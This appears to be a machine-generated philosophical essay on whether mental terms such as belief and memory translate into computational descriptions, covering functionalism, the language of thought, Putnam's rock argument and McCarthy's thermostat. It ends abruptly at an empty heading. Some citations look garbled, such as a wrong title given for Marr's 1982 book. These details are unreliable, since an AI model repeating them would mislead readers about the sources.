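# Whether human and computational concepts of thought can be translated into one another

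## What it would mean to translate between mental and computational terms

People describe computers with words first used for people, and they describe minds with words from computing. A programmer who sees an AI system try to open a missing file might say that "the model believes the file exists". A psychologist who sees a woman recall an acquaintance's name after some effort might say that "she retrieved the name from memory". Both sentences would sound ordinary in a laboratory, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether either is literally true and what would make it so.

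The disagreement concerns two ways of talking. Mental vocabulary consists of words such as *believe*, *want*, *understand*, *reason* and *remember*, as people ordinarily use them about each other. A computational description treats a system as passing through states according to rules that refer only to inputs, internal states and outputs. Whether machines have conscious experience is a separate question, though some arguments link the two. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, so an answer about experience would not by itself settle the question about belief.

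### What the two sentences claim

The programmer's sentence attributes a propositional attitude, which is a mental state, such as a belief or desire, whose content can be expressed by a that-clause. The programmer may believe, hope or doubt that the file exists, and these are different attitudes with the same content. Each such state has a functional role, which consists of its typical causes, its effects, and its interactions with other states. Someone who believes the file exists may have seen it in a folder, will try to open it if she wants its contents, and will be surprised by an error message.

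They also have intentionality, a technical term for being about something, which has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The belief can be about a file that somebody deleted yesterday, so it can be mistaken. This possibility of error is hard to find in ordinary physical things such as a footprint, which carries information about a foot but is never mistaken about it.

Theories that try to explain how a physical system can make errors usually start from representation. In their survey of current debates, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that these theories have converged on two conditions: an internal state must reliably carry information about something, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Under these conditions alone, a state could never be wrong. Suppose that flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain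 state in a frog's nervous system. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee", and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no error. Most theorists therefore add that the state must have a function. The frog's state stands for flies because evolution, or in other cases learning, selected it for its role in catching flies. A representation, then, is an internal state that carries information about something, is used because it carries that information, and can be wrong.

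The "model" in the programmer's sentence is a language model, a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text. The network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. As Millière and Buckner explain, it operates on tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁); after "To be or not to" it may give the highest probability to "be". During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error of these predictions over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. In the dominant design, the transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers, and successive layers update the list with weighted information from the other tokens, using an operation that engineers named "attention".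 To write, the model adds a likely next token to the sequence and repeats the computation. Engineers usually train the model further, on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it can converse and do tasks as an assistant. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that the system only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. They call this inference the redescription fallacy, since the objective used to train a system is not a full account of what the system does.

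The psychologist's sentence raises a different difficulty. In everyday speech it may mean only that the woman remembered the name, but as a psychological claim it implies a stored item, a search, and a copying of that item. To judge the claim, we need to know what kind of explanation it offers, and the usual guide is a scheme from the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which we can understand an information-processing device and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

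At the level of computational theory, the question is what the device does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplies them because addition fits what everyone expects of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr held that these rules define addition. At the level of representation and algorithm, the question is how the device does it. The register may hold prices as decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits, and carry when the sum exceeds nine; with binary numerals the steps would differ. At the level of implementation, the question is which physical parts carry out the steps.

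The levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds from right to left may be following the cash register's algorithm without any transistors. Two systems can also share a computational theory but use different algorithms. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio published one algorithm in 1976 and another in 1979 for matching the images from the two eyes to recover depth, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception convinced Marr that the brain uses something roughly like the later algorithm, not the earlier one. "She retrieved the name from memory" should be analyzed in the same way. Nobody doubts that the woman produced a name she had learned earlier. The claim that her brain searched a store to find it is about the algorithm, and experiments could count against it.

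### Words, explanations and concepts

The claim that mental and computational terms translate into one another can mean any of three things. Word translation is the claim that a mental word refers to the same property when people apply it to a machine as when they apply it to a person. Explanatory mapping is the claim that a computational model describes how a person or a brain actually does something. Concept sharing is the claim that a person and a machine sort or represent things in ways that an investigator can match to each other.

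Word translation can succeed where explanatory mapping fails. In an interview with Public Seminar, the philosopher Luciano Floridi compared AI systems to a dishwasher. He can wash the dishes or the machine can, and a visitor who sees only clean dishes cannot tell which of them did it. Floridi concluded that the result tells us nothing about the nature of the process. That goes too far, because results include failures, and Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Floridi did not discuss the word *wash* itself, which translates well because the dishwasher really does wash the dishes. The explanatory mapping still fails completely, since describing jets of water in a closed box does not explain how a person washes with a sponge. The word *scrub* does not apply to the machine, because it describes a manner of washing that the machine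 does not use. Much of the dispute about *believe* and *understand* is over whether they are more like *scrub*, which requires a particular way of doing the task, or more like *wash*, which does not.

The opposite combination also occurs. If the child and the cash register follow the same steps, the register's program is a correct explanatory mapping of the child's addition at the level of the algorithm, yet hardly anyone would say that the register *knows* what a price is. Concept sharing can also hold when the other two fail. A machine that measures reflected light might sort tomatoes into the same ripe and unripe piles as an experienced grower. Its categories would match hers, but it need not work as her eyes and hands do, and the match gives no reason to say that it *thinks* the tomatoes are ripe.

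### Four grades of success

Each kind of translation can also succeed to different degrees. In the least successful case, two fields share only a word. For example, AI researchers call a system's inaccurate output a "hallucination". Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, point out that this has little to do with a human hallucination, which is a disturbing perceptual experience without an outside stimulus. If *believes* is used this way, the programmer's sentence is jargon for something like "the system issued a command to open the file".

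To draw an analogy is to make a stronger claim, that the parts of one thing relate to each other somewhat as the parts of another do, closely enough to suggest what to look for. Palmer and Kimchi (1986) described the intuitive basis of information-processing psychology as a theoretical analogy between mental activity and a program running on a computer. An analogy can guide research for decades without committing anyone to the view that a memory is a stored file.

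A translation can also rest on a property that both sides share at a general level of description, as with *horsepower*. Floridi and Nobre recount how James Watt, to sell steam engines to customers who owned horses, measured the work of a mining horse at roughly 33,000 pounds lifted one foot in one minute. Nobody now looks for hooves inside an engine, and they hope that people may one day stop looking for psychological properties inside computers. But the example can equally support the view that computers could share such properties with people. The word came to name a rate of work, which horses and engines both have, so an engine of ten horsepower literally has ten times the power of Watt's standard horse. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed something similar for belief. On Millière and Buckner's account, he would look in AI systems for "generalized propositional attitudes", states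 that resemble belief and desire when their specifically human features are set aside.

Full identity is the most demanding grade. It requires the model's belief to be the same state as the programmer's belief, as water is the same substance as H₂O, so that whatever is essential to one is present in the other. Someone who defends a general common property and someone who rejects full identity can both be right, so they may not actually disagree.

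### How the vocabularies became mixed

Translation between mental and computational terms began with Turing's description of a person calculating. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) wanted to define exactly which numbers a finite procedure can calculate. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations, and Turing broke that person's work into simple steps. He imagined a clerk writing symbols on a strip of paper divided into squares. What the clerk does next depends on the symbols he is observing and on his "state of mind". He can take in only so many squares at once; no one can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He has a finite number of relevant states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that he would confuse them. In a single step he changes one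 symbol, or shifts his gaze to nearby squares, and perhaps changes his state of mind.

Turing then described a machine with one condition, or "m-configuration", for each of the clerk's states of mind. A table determines the machine's next move from its current condition and the symbol it is reading. He wrote that the machine is "directly aware" of one symbol at a time and can remember others it has "seen". The quotation marks around "directly aware" and "seen" are Turing's, and he did not put any around "remember".

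Turing also showed how to do without the clerk's state of mind. The clerk could do one step at a sitting, leave himself a note of instructions for the next step, then go away and forget everything. Turing wrote that the note is the counterpart of the state of mind. The machine therefore reproduces only what such a note could hold, which excludes the clerk's boredom and any grasp of what the numbers were for. The 1936 argument is a strong case for mapping one human activity, calculation by rule, onto a machine, and Turing claimed no more for it there. In 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* recounts, he applied computability to the mind-body problem, in a paper that also predicted a change in how people would talk about machines.

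McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the brain. A neuron either fires or does not, so one can write its firing at a given moment as a proposition, true or false, and write the wiring between neurons as "and", "or" and "not". One of their examples was an illusion: a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels cold. Let N₁ and N₂ be receptors for heat and cold, let N₃ and N₄ be neurons whose firing goes with the sensations of heat and cold, and count time in steps of one synaptic delay. Then:

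N₃(t) ≡ N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) ≡ N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired and then stopped. The cold neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired for two steps in a row.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons learn and change their thresholds. They showed that fictitious, unchanging nets could give the same results, but denied that this formal equivalence was "a factual explanation". They made a bolder claim about meaning, that all psychic events have an "intentional" character because a neuron's activity is "inherently propositional". Their own example counts against this claim. The proposition they attach to the heat neuron is "heat, or cold that stopped", which is true even during the illusion, when brief cold feels like heat. Nothing in the calculus marks the sensation of heat as a mistake.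 This is the same problem as the frog's fly-or-bee case, and logical notation does not solve it.

By the 1960s psychologists were borrowing ideas from computers. Ulric Neisser, in the 1967 book that launched cognitive psychology as a field, compared the psychologist's task to that of a man trying to discover how a computer has been programmed. If the program seems to store and reuse information, the man would want to know what "routines" or "procedures" it uses to do so.

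Floridi and Nobre call this process conceptual borrowing. A young discipline lacks technical terms of its own, so it takes them, along with some of their associations, from neighbouring disciplines. They list terms borrowed in both directions.

| Word | Borrowed by | Meaning in its new field |
|---|---|---|
| memory | AI | how a system stores data so that it can recover past states or outputs |
| synapse | AI | a connection between artificial neurons that grows stronger or weaker |
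| belief, desire, intention | AI | an artificial agent's models, goals and choices |
| coding | brain and cognitive sciences | representing information in distinct patterns of neural activity |
| channel | brain and cognitive sciences | a pathway that carries information between brain regions |
| capacity | brain and cognitive sciences | the most information that a population of neurons can code |

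The field of AI got its name in much the same way. John McCarthy, who coined it, recalled in a 1973 debate that he had needed a title when seeking money for a summer study in 1956. An earlier collection called "Automata Studies" had disappointed him by attracting papers about automata. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of the field, tried "complex information processing", which McCarthy thought was too neutral to identify anything.

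Some words have been borrowed in both directions. *Memory* was applied first to people and then to computers, and the computer's storing and retrieving then became a theory of how people remember, so "she retrieved the name from memory" reflects both borrowings. Floridi and Nobre think such borrowing misleads people about both machines and brains. Talk of machine "learning" leads people to look for a likeness to human learning, and neuroscientists who find brain activity that tracks a variable in their model sometimes write as if the brain were really running the model. The warning is fair, but the history of a borrowed word cannot show that the word is false in its new use. Floridi and Nobre themselves note that *alcohol* comes from the Arabic name of an eyeliner powder, and that origin doesn't make any claim about ethanol less accurate. They also judge that AI systems are not intelligent,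 but that claim needs an argument about intelligence.

### Five positions

Philosophers have argued for several positions. Computationalists hold that thinking is a kind of computation, so a mental word and a computational description can refer to the same state. Others hold that mental words describe patterns in what a creature or machine does and is disposed to do, whatever its internal workings. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein reply that "the machine thinks" and "the brain thinks" are neither true nor false, because the rules for using *think* give these sentences no meaning. John Searle and other critics hold that "the machine thinks" is meaningful but false, because thought requires more than manipulating symbols by rule. Revisionists doubt that the inherited words deserve this much deference, and would redefine or replace them where that would be more useful.

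## The view that thinking is computation

Computationalists defend full identity, the most demanding grade of translation. They hold that believing or wanting something is being in a certain kind of computational state, whatever the creature or machine is made of. If they are right and a model is organized in the right way, "the model believes the file exists" can be true in the same sense as "the programmer believes the file exists". This leaves open whether any existing machine is organized that way.

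The view is a form of functionalism, the theory that a state's functional role makes it the mental state it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes functionalism as still the most widely accepted theory of mental states. Computationalists add that a computational description can specify these roles.

### State 1 of a drinks machine

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the view its modern form in the 1960s. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, and he used automata theory to define functional states. In *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) used the standard illustration, a machine that sells Coke. In the version in MIT's lecture notes, a Coke costs ten cents, and the machine takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

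| Input | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | no output; go to state 2 | emit a Coke; go to state 1 |
| Dime | emit a Coke; stay in state 1 | emit a Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

A customer who puts a nickel into a Coke machine in state 1 gets nothing, but the machine moves to state 2. A second nickel then produces a Coke and returns the machine to state 1. State 1 resembles wanting a dime, and state 2 resembles wanting a nickel. Block remarked that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine desires anything. Functionalists claim that a person's desires relate to an enormously larger table of states, inputs and outputs in the same way that these two states relate to the machine's table.

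What, then, is state 1? The table contains nothing about levers or circuits, so the only possible answer is a description of how the state fits in. A machine is in state 1 if it has some property P and there is another property Q such that:

- with P, a nickel produces nothing and the machine changes to Q;
- with P, a dime produces a Coke and the machine keeps P;
- with Q, a nickel produces a Coke and the machine changes to P;
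- with Q, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel and the machine changes to P.

The definition no longer uses the names "state 1" and "state 2". Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, defined the states of a simple counting automaton this way and concluded that the nature of such a state is entirely relational. P might be the position of a lever in one machine and an electric charge in another. Block called these physical properties the realizations of the state. The definition still rules out many choices of P and Q. For example, swapping them makes the first line false, because a nickel in state 2 does produce a Coke.

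Functionalism defines mental states partly by their relations to one another. This separates it from behaviorism, the older view that a mental state is only a disposition to respond to stimuli in certain ways. A woman who wants an ice cream will reach for the cone in front of her, but, as Block pointed out, she won't if she believes it holds axle grease. Her desire has no typical behavior apart from her beliefs. Putnam had also imagined a community of perfect actors who are in pain but have all the behavioral dispositions of people who are not.

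Putnam replaced the simple table with a probabilistic one to describe real organisms. It gives the probability of each next state and each movement, given the current state and sensory inputs. In his account, a creature that can feel pain must also have something like an ordering of preferences, be able to learn from experience, and have sensors that normally signal damage. It is in pain when it receives inputs from those sensors that have a high negative value in its preference ordering.

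Putnam's main argument for this hypothesis was that its rival, the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, is biologically implausible. That theory requires one physical state that is present in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain and absent from every possible creature that cannot feel pain. If even hunger had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, the theory that every mental state is a brain state would fail. A common functional organization is much more likely, because people already use function to identify these states. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it did not seek drink and stop when satisfied. Putnam conceded that evolution might have produced the same physical state twice, as it produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals. His argument therefore depends on an empirical judgment about what is likely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia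 of Philosophy notes that some philosophers have recently defended the brain-state theory as more inclusive than it seemed.

Putnam's hypothesis was about what pain is, not what the word *pain* means. He observed that temperature is average molecular energy, even though the two concepts differ and people felt heat long before they knew of molecules. Likewise, a computational description could refer to the same state as *believes* without being a synonym for it. The claim of identity is therefore not refuted if engineers and ordinary speakers mean different things by their words.

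### Defining all the mental words together

Nobody has a complete table for people like the one for the drinks machine. People know a lot about how mental states interact, but this ordinary knowledge seems useless for definitions because it explains belief by desire and desire by belief. The philosopher David Lewis showed how to avoid the circle. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagined a detective who gathers everyone in a country house and blames a murder on three conspirators, whom he calls X, Y and Z. The detective recounts what they did, starting when X and the victim were partners in the Ugandan gold fields. The listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but they understand that the names refer to whichever three people did all these things. Lewis had already argued in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) that the same general method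 defines the new terms of a scientific theory.

Block applied the method to a theory of pain that he called ridiculously simple. Pin pricks cause pain; pain causes worry and loud noises; worry causes brow wrinkling. To define the mental words, replace each with a variable and say that something fills each place:

y is in pain if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that (pin pricks cause x₁, and x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises, and x₂ causes brow wrinkling), and y has x₁.

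The definition of worry is the same except that it ends with "y has x₂". Neither definition contains a mental word, so neither is circular. A serious version would put all of common-sense or scientific psychology inside the brackets.

On Block's account, Lewis distinguished *pain* from *having pain*. He took *pain* to name whatever state fills the role in a given kind of creature, which may be a brain state in a person and a circuit state in a robot, just as "the winning number" may be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. The person and the robot would share *having pain*, since each has a state that fills the role, though those states would be physically unlike. Putnam instead identified pain with the functional state itself. The difference matters little for the sentence about the model and the file, because on either view "believes" would apply to the model and the programmer for the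 same reason.

If mental states are defined together, a small difference in one can change all the others. Suppose one person says "damn" when she stubs her toe and another says "darn". Block and the philosopher Jerry Fodor noted that this difference can matter psychologically, so a complete theory must include it. The two people's pains then have different effects and so differ in role, as do their desires to avoid pain, the beliefs that interact with those desires, and so on. The two would have almost no mental states in common, and a machine without toes would have even fewer in common with either. A functionalist can leave such details out, but then needs a principle for deciding which details count. Block thought such a principle might exist for pain, but warned that success with pain would not automatically carry over to belief.

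### Sentences in the head

Beliefs raise another problem for the table, which would need a separate entry for believing that grass is green, believing that grass is blue, and so on without limit. Because these entries would be unrelated, the table would show no connection between the belief that John loves Mary and the belief that Mary loves John.

Fodor's solution, in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, was to propose that mental states have parts. On his account, someone who believes that John loves Mary has in her brain a structure that works like a sentence and means that John loves Mary. Her belief is a computational relation to that sentence, meaning that her brain stores it and uses it as a premise when she reasons and plans. If she hopes that John loves Mary, her brain uses the same sentence differently, for instance as something to bring about. The inner language need not be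 English, because infants and animals seem to think without any public language.

This account explains how a physical process can produce results that fit the meaning of its symbols. For example, a device might follow the single rule that whenever the strings "if A then B" and "A" are both in storage, it adds "B". The rule concerns only the shapes of the strings, but if the stored strings are true, the added string will also be true, whatever A and B are about. Fodor thought that reasoning works like this on a large scale. In his view, the brain responds to the physical form of its sentences, and its rules ensure that the results fit what the sentences mean.

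He supported the hypothesis with two observations about thought, both of which Block reports. Thought is productive, meaning that there seems to be no limit to the number of things a person could in principle believe, even though her brain is finite. A finite stock of inner words and rules for combining them would explain this, as it explains the productivity of English. Thought is also systematic, meaning that anyone who can believe that Mary loves John can also believe that John loves Mary. This would follow if both beliefs were arrangements of the same inner words.

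Not every functionalist accepted this. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, reports that Lewis criticized a rival theory of content for its commitment to what he called "language-of-thoughtism". The most direct challenge came from research on neural networks, which process lists of numbers and contain nothing that looks like a sentence. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way for such lists to encode who loves whom. A small example shows how it works. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1). Let the role of lover also be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To put a person in a role, multiply each of the person's numbers by each of the role's numbers, and then add the results for the two people:

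John loves Mary: (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2)

Mary loves John: (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

No segment of (2, 0, 0, 2) is a symbol for John, since every number in the list depends on both people. The lover can still be recovered by adding the first two numbers together, then the last two. The first list gives (2, 2), which is twice John, and the second gives (2, −2), which is twice Mary. A network that can form one of these lists has what it needs to form the other, so it is systematic without inner sentences.

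Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that John's numbers are not present in the combined list and so cannot cause anything, whereas a written "John" is present whenever the whole sentence is. They added that an engineer could build a network that handled only one of the two thoughts, so the network approach would not explain why human thought is systematic. The first point shows that the lists are not sentences, which Smolensky's supporters can accept, because the whole list can have the right effects. The second applies equally to Fodor's own view, since a programmer can write a symbol system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Systematicity is therefore good evidence that beliefs have some combinatorial structure, but much weaker evidence that this structure is a language. Computationalism is compatible with either structure, because multiplying and adding lists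 of numbers is also computation.

### The rock and the wall

Some critics of computationalism argue that computation could not do everything people do, citing Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof or the frame problem of finding what is relevant to a decision. Putnam himself came to make nearly the opposite objection. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that computational descriptions are so easy to satisfy that an ordinary rock satisfies all of them. If having a belief is running the right program, and a rock runs every program, then the rock has every belief that anyone has.

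Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, which are machines like the drinks machine, with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam began with automata that have no inputs or outputs.

1. A rock is open to its surroundings, including radiation and gravity from natural clocks such as the moving bodies of the solar system. Its complete physical state is therefore never exactly the same twice.
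2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals, and let s₁ to s₇ be the collections of complete physical states that the rock passes through in each. No two collections overlap.
3. Choose any automaton, for example one that alternates between states A and B and so goes through ABABABA.
4. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
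5. The rock then goes through *abababa*. Given its physical state and the influences on it, the laws of nature made each change happen, so *a* caused *b* and *b* caused *a*, just as the automaton requires.

Nothing depends on the choice of rock or automaton, so the conclusion is general.

The same trick works for arithmetic. Suppose a rock on a windowsill warms from 20.1 to 20.2 to 20.3 degrees Celsius between 12:00 and 12:02, and each temperature stands for a complete physical state. Program A starts with 2, adds 3, and doubles the result. Program B starts with 2, doubles it, and adds 3.

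| Time | Rock | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20.1 °C | 2 | 2 |
| 12:01 | 20.2 °C | 5 | 4 |
| 12:02 | 20.3 °C | 10 | 7 |

If a physical system runs a program whenever its successive states match the program's one to one, then the rock has computed at the same time that (2 + 3) × 2 is 10 and that 2 × 2 + 3 is 7.

John Searle reached a similar result in 1990, with less detail. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. A big enough wall, he argued, would run any program, including any program in the brain. Searle inferred that observers assign computation to physical things, as people assign value to banknotes, and that it is not a feature of the physical world. Putnam inferred from his own result that functionalism could not be the foundation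 of a theory of mind. He had come close to that result in the 1967 paper, where he noted in passing that everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some description, but he treated the fact as harmless.

### What it takes to run a program

The rock example is clearly flawed, because whoever wrote the table had to work out 5 and 10 first, and nobody could learn the answer from the rock. Chalmers allowed "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" to count as a state, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states. He objected that a program is a set of conditional rules, which the rock obeys only by accident. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have cooled from 20.2 degrees, and the state for 5 would not have led to the state for 10. Program A also has rules for cases that never came up. Had it started with 4, it would have reached 7 and then 14, but no state of the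 rock corresponds to 4. A pocket calculator follows its rules despite such changes in its surroundings, and it has states for other inputs. Chalmers concluded that the rock matched a trace of the program, the record of a single run, without having the program's structure.

Block made the same point about a bucket of water at which someone shouts "one" twice. An observer can pair the bucket's successive conditions with the states of an automaton that reports whether it has received an odd or even number of ones. But a real automaton of that kind would have responded differently to "zero", and as far as anyone knows, the bucket would not have.

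Chalmers then found that his reply was not strong enough. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and has a scratch on its surface, which can be in any of several positions and stays where it is. Position 1 stands for a start with 2, and position 2 for a start with 4. When the scratch is in position 2, we label the clock's first three ticks 4, 7 and 14. Every rule now holds, because the rock would have gone through the other sequence if the scratch had been in the other position, and clouds make no difference. Chalmers proved that any system with a clock and a "dial" like the scratch realizes every automaton without inputs. He took this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since their states can only follow one another in fixed sequences, while a person's next state depends on what happens to her.

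Requiring a system to have the right inputs and outputs limits which computations it can count as performing, but less than one might hope. Putnam argued that any system with an automaton's inputs and outputs realizes every automaton that shares them, so functionalism would collapse into behaviorism, the view it was supposed to replace. His construction fails because it covers only the inputs that actually arrive, but Chalmers repaired it by adding a memory that enters a distinct state for every possible sequence of inputs. With such a memory and a dial, a device that always outputs zero would count as testing whether each number is prime and outputting zero either way, though nobody would say that it tests for primes.

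He responded by requiring structure inside each state. In what he called a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], and the rules give each component's next value from the present values of the components and the inputs. To run the program, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and every combination of values must lead to the right next combination. Program A, for example, can have two components, a step counter and a register that holds the number. The rock's clock could be the step counter, but something else in the rock must go from a state for 2 to a state for 5 to a state for 10. The scratch cannot do this because it never moves, so the trick that worked for undivided states fails here. A brain or a computer has far more components than Program A.

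Chalmers admitted that his account wrongly counts some impossibly large systems as running programs. In these systems, every component copies the state of all the others at every step, so each combination of states leaves a unique record, and an observer can label the records at will. With three components, such a system triples in size at each step and after 100 steps is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers also suspected that his demand for separate regions was too strict, since an ordinary computer may move the same item of data from place to place. Both faults matter for a finished theory of computation, but neither gives any reason to think that rocks or walls compute.

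Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program running on a given input. He objected to Chalmers that if two systems go through the same states, it is odd to think that one has a mind and the other lacks one only because of what each would have done in circumstances that never arose. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had argued that blocking a part of the system that is idle at the time should not switch off someone's conscious experience, a related difficulty that Chalmers acknowledged but did not fully answer. The objection is serious for experience, which happens at a time, but it has little force against belief. The functional role of a belief already includes what the believer would do in other circumstances, so a person can believe that the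 file exists even on days when nobody looks for it.

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of cognitive science, defined computation in terms of mechanisms instead of mappings. On the mechanistic account he began to publish in 2007, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating some medium according to a rule. The rule must concern differences between parts of the medium, regardless of what the medium is made of. A calculator meets these conditions, but the rock does not, even with a clock and a scratch, because nothing in it has the function of adding. A stomach has the function of processing food, but its operation depends on the food's chemistry, so digestion is not computation.

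The account relies on a notion of function that itself needs support. If functions came only from design or natural selection, then a chance-formed object exactly like a calculator would not compute, even though it gave all the right answers. Piccinini's later work ties functions to what a part regularly contributes to the goals of organisms, which would let the object compute once somebody used it. He also argued that a mechanism can compute without representing anything. If so, even after proving that the brain computes, a computationalist would need another theory to explain how its states come to be about Paris or about files.

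### What the replies leave undecided

Chalmers accepted that one physical system usually runs several programs at once. A laptop may run a browser and a spreadsheet, and both descriptions of it are objectively correct. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf raised a different issue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021). They argued that a system's physical workings often do not determine which function it computes. A standard example is a component with two inputs whose output voltage is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. If high voltage means "true", the component computes "and". If high voltage means "false", the output is "false" only when both inputs are "false", so the same component computes "or". Under both readings, the component meets every counterfactual requirement and counts as a computing mechanism by Piccinini's definition.

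This does not revive the objection about the rock, because the component's causal organization is fixed and anyone can discover it by experiment. Only the labels are open to choice. A machine functionalist can even welcome the result, because the drinks machine's states never depended on their labels. The result is a problem for using computation to explain what a mental state is about. Believing that the file exists *and* is readable differs from believing that it exists *or* is readable, and a description of voltages that fits both readings cannot account for the difference. Some philosophers, including Oron Shagrir, conclude that a state's content helps to determine which computation the system performs. Anyone who accepts this cannot then explain content by computation alone. The alternative is to look outside the component, at what its inputs come from and what its outputs are used for.

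### Why Putnam gave up functionalism

Putnam had several reasons for abandoning the view he had introduced, and the triviality argument has been the weakest of them since Chalmers's reply. Another came from his work on meaning in the 1970s. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A woman there who knows no chemistry could match a woman on Earth in every internal computational state. Yet when each thinks "water is wet", the woman on Earth is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Putnam concluded that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and on the community whose words she uses, so no program inside her can determine it alone.

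Block describes two ways for functionalists to respond. They can extend the theory's inputs and outputs beyond the skin, so that the role of a belief about water includes dealings with actual water. Or they can keep the theory inside the body and say that it captures a narrower content that the two women share, though there is no agreed account of what that content is. The first response keeps functionalism but weakens the hope that believing is fully identical to running a program. Two copies of one program could then differ in what they believe, and an investigator would have to examine a machine's connections with water as well as its code to know whether it believes anything about water.

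Putnam's remaining reason extended his own earlier argument. He had rejected the brain-state theory because creatures with different chemistry, such as an octopus and a mammal, can share a mental state. In *Representation and Reality* he argued that creatures with different programs can share one too. Two people may both believe that there are many cats in the neighborhood even though they learned it in different ways, draw different conclusions from it, and would disagree about what counts as a cat. If they share that belief, it is not because their computational states match. A functionalist can look for a more abstract description that fits both programs, as Putnam once did for the octopus and the mammal. By 1988 he doubted that any such description could be given in computational terms, because people decide whether two thinkers share a belief by interpreting what they say and do as a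 whole, allowing for differences in their other beliefs.

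## The view that mental words describe patterns of conduct

Putnam came to think that people decide what someone believes by interpreting her words and actions as a whole. If so, they could perhaps do the same with a machine whose program they have never seen. Several philosophers, and one founder of AI, have held that ascribing a belief requires only this kind of interpretation. On their view, a system believes that a file exists if ascribing that belief to it, together with suitable goals and other beliefs, explains and predicts what it does. The truth of the programmer's sentence about her model would then depend on how the model behaves, and the sentence would not have to refer to any particular state of the network.

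### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy applied this idea to very simple machines, writing in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". His thermostat could have only three beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its one goal was that the room should be OK. Searle found this absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had and getting these three in reply.

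According to McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascription was most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known.

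Suppose a house is freezing, the furnace is off, and a lamp stands directly under the thermostat. If the owner concludes that the thermostat "believes the room is too hot", she can look for whatever is warming the sensor and leave the furnace alone. McCarthy observed that programmers often correct faults this way, first diagnosing a false belief and then reading only enough of the program to find out how the error arose.

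McCarthy argued that even someone with a complete listing of a program has reasons to ascribe beliefs to it. That person usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment. A simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about its behavior. McCarthy acknowledged that these reasons all come from limits on what people can find out. A critic could reply that the beliefs are a convenience for observers who know too little, and that nothing in the machine corresponds to them.

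### Predicting a move in chess

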